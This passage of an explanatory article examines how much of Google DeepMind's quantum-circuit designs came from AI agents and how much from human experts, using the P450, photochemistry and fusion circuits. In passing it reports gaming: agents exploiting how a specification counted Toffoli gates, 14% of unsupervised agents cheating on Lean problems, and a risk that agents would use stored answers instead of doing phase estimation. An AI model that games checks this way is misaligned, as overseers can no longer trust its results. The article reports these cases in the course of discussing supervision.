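These accounts are compatible if supervision meant watching the searches and stepping in when a specification or method needed to change. For example, people had to notice that agents were exploiting the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, and had to tell the arcsine agents to switch to Lean. Neither required giving the agents ideas for circuits. The risk of cheating was also a good reason to watch the agents. Faisal reports that in a September experiment cited by Google DeepMind, 14% of unsupervised agents cheated on Lean mathematics problems.

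The researchers say nobody steered the search, but outsiders can't check this against the prompts, which are unpublished. Researchers could also influence a search without suggesting a design, for instance by choosing when to launch another team and which circuit it starts from.

Other groups describe the division between human and AI work differently. Anthropic says Claude was "working largely on its own" in its search for quantum circuits, though people occasionally prompted it. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 discussion of AI agents in science, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to start the day by reviewing their agents' overnight work and adjusting its direction, which would be more steering than the quantum researchers say they did.

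### Published ideas in the P450 circuit

The main idea in the P450 circuit concerns how a quantum computer records which Hamiltonian term it is applying. The baseline stores the term's number in binary and uses it to look up rotation angles in a table. The angles fill a 247-qubit register, about half of the baseline's 481 qubits.

The alternative is a one-hot register, which has one qubit for each term and sets only the chosen term's qubit to 1. With four terms, for example, the register holds 0010 when the circuit has chosen the third. If a bit of an angle should be 1 for the first and third terms, two CNOT gates controlled by those terms' qubits can set it. Once the register is ready, reading the angles therefore adds nothing to the T count.

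Caesura and colleagues had considered this in 2025 and found it narrowly worse than the standard method because it needs more qubits. They suggested mixing one-hot and binary encodings. The project's model has 261 lists of orbital weights. The agents' circuit uses 333 qubits, of which 116 store the molecule's electrons. That leaves 217, too few to give every list its own qubit.

A mix of binary and one-hot encoding can use far fewer qubits than one-hot encoding alone. The 261 lists form nine groups of 29, so a circuit could, for example, store the group as a four-bit number and the position within it in 29 one-hot qubits. This would take 33 qubits, though the circuit would need some AND operations to combine the two parts.

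The agents turned the suggestion into a complete circuit. They used mixed encodings both to look up the terms' weights and to supply the rotation angles, and proved that the resulting energy estimate is accurate enough. The idea accounts for most of the qubit saving and nearly all of the T-gate saving per step. It is unclear whether the agents got it from the 2025 paper or arrived at it independently.

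### Published ideas in the photochemistry circuit

Three changes account for almost all of the T-gate saving in each photochemistry walk step, and all three have precedents.

A carbon nucleus has a charge of 6, so it attracts an electron as strongly as six separate unit charges at the same point. Su and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a circuit could create an equal superposition of many branches and use simple logic to assign each nucleus as many branches as its charge, such as six for carbon and one for hydrogen. This avoids preparing a superposition with unequal weights, which takes more computation. Their proposal was for fixed nuclei, and another study extended it to moving ones. The agents used the method for every weight in the Hamiltonian, including the weights for pairs of particles.

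The 2021 paper also used measurements to erase temporary copies of momentum bits, much as the agents' circuit erases its copies of particle coordinates. The new way of calculating 1/r draws on a 2012 paper by Goyal and Sigman about simulating a class of polynomials by random sampling. The circuit compares a number derived from r² with three others in superposition, counts how many of the three are smaller, and uses the count to choose a stored coefficient. The average of these coefficients over the superposition closely approximates 1/r, without the multiplication the baseline needs.

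| Part of the walk step | T gates in the baseline | T gates in the new circuit | Share of the saving per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing two particles' coordinates together | 46,800 | 25,102 | 36% |
| Preparing the weights | 22,500 | 1,256 | 36% |
| Calculating 1/r | 19,800 | 3,060 | 28% |

By this count, nearly three-quarters of the saving per step came from changes with a precedent in Su and colleagues' paper. A lower λ also reduced the number of walk steps in the whole circuit by a factor of about 2.7.

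These changes were not obvious, even though they had a precedent. Nathan Wiebe co-wrote both the 2021 paper whose idea the agents applied and the February 2026 photochemistry estimate that serves as the baseline, yet the baseline prepares its weights by a less efficient method.

### An idea with no cited precedent

The fusion circuit is the best evidence that the agents produced something new. Its main subroutine deals with electrons that are close to a proton or to another electron. For each electron at a given grid point, the circuit multiplies the amplitude by i in one branch and by −i in the other. With n electrons at the point, the average of the two branches is:

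**(iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ) / 2 = cos(πn/2)**

For n = 0, 1 and 2 electrons, the average is 1, 0 and −1 respectively. This matches 1 − n, which the circuit needs to reproduce the force up to a constant. For three electrons, the average is 0 instead of −2, but three electrons can never be at the same point. Because the average is always between −1 and 1, λ no longer has to allow for many electrons at one point.

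The final circuit needs 12.8 times fewer walk steps than the baseline, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues call the approach their main innovation for this problem and cite no earlier use of the subroutine. The missing citation doesn't prove the idea is new, but the researchers know this literature unusually well.

### The experts on the team

The team includes the fusion and P450 baselines' lead authors, as well as people who developed many of the underlying methods. Nicholas Rubin and Ryan Babbush worked with Su on the 2021 paper. Babbush was also first author of a 2018 paper that Shirobokov and colleagues cite for the lookup tables and the weight-preparation method that the agents replaced. Guang Hao Low co-wrote the 2019 paper on the type of walk step that the fusion circuit repeats.

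Experts like these know which assumptions matter and where a published algorithm can be improved, so their specifications may have given the agents an unusually good start. But they had also spent years reducing the resources these algorithms need by hand, and the agents still found large reductions that the experts had not published.

### How much of the design was the agents' own

Faisal wrote that Google DeepMind "handed much of that job" of circuit design to agents. The evidence supports this account of who did the work. By the researchers' account, the agents received no circuit ideas, proposed the changes themselves and wrote proofs covering thousands of qubits. The agents' use of earlier papers doesn't weaken the claim, since human researchers also draw on earlier work. Finding the right published idea, adapting it and fitting it into the rest of a circuit is a large part of algorithm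 design.

People arguably deserve more of the credit because the agents started with published algorithms, and the simulations kept the basic plan of repeating a walk step. Experts had also defined each task precisely enough for a computer to judge the result. Few scientific problems come in that form, and Shirobokov and colleagues do not report how long the specifications took to write. If each one took months, the agents would have replaced a smaller part of the work than the reduction factors suggest.

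How much the experts contributed varied by problem. In P450, the agents developed an explicit human suggestion, and in photochemistry they combined several known techniques. In fusion, the specification included the relevant physical fact, and the agents worked out how to use it. The results show that agents can do the design work, some of it original, within a well-defined problem. They give no evidence that agents could have chosen these problems or written the specifications, because people did both.

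In its July discussion, Google DeepMind offered a reason for dividing the work this way: agents make ideas abundant and relatively easy to produce, but testing them usually remains slow and expensive. Mathematics and computer science are partial exceptions because of tools such as Lean. Alex Davies, who leads the company's work on AI for mathematics, imagines machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

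The quantum project is close to that picture, but it also relied on expertise people had gained by designing circuits themselves. To protect the P450 specification against stored answers, researchers had to know how phase estimation works and how an agent might avoid doing it. Google DeepMind warns that agents could leave new scientists without the judgment needed to use them well, and suggests that graduate training may need periods of work without agents.
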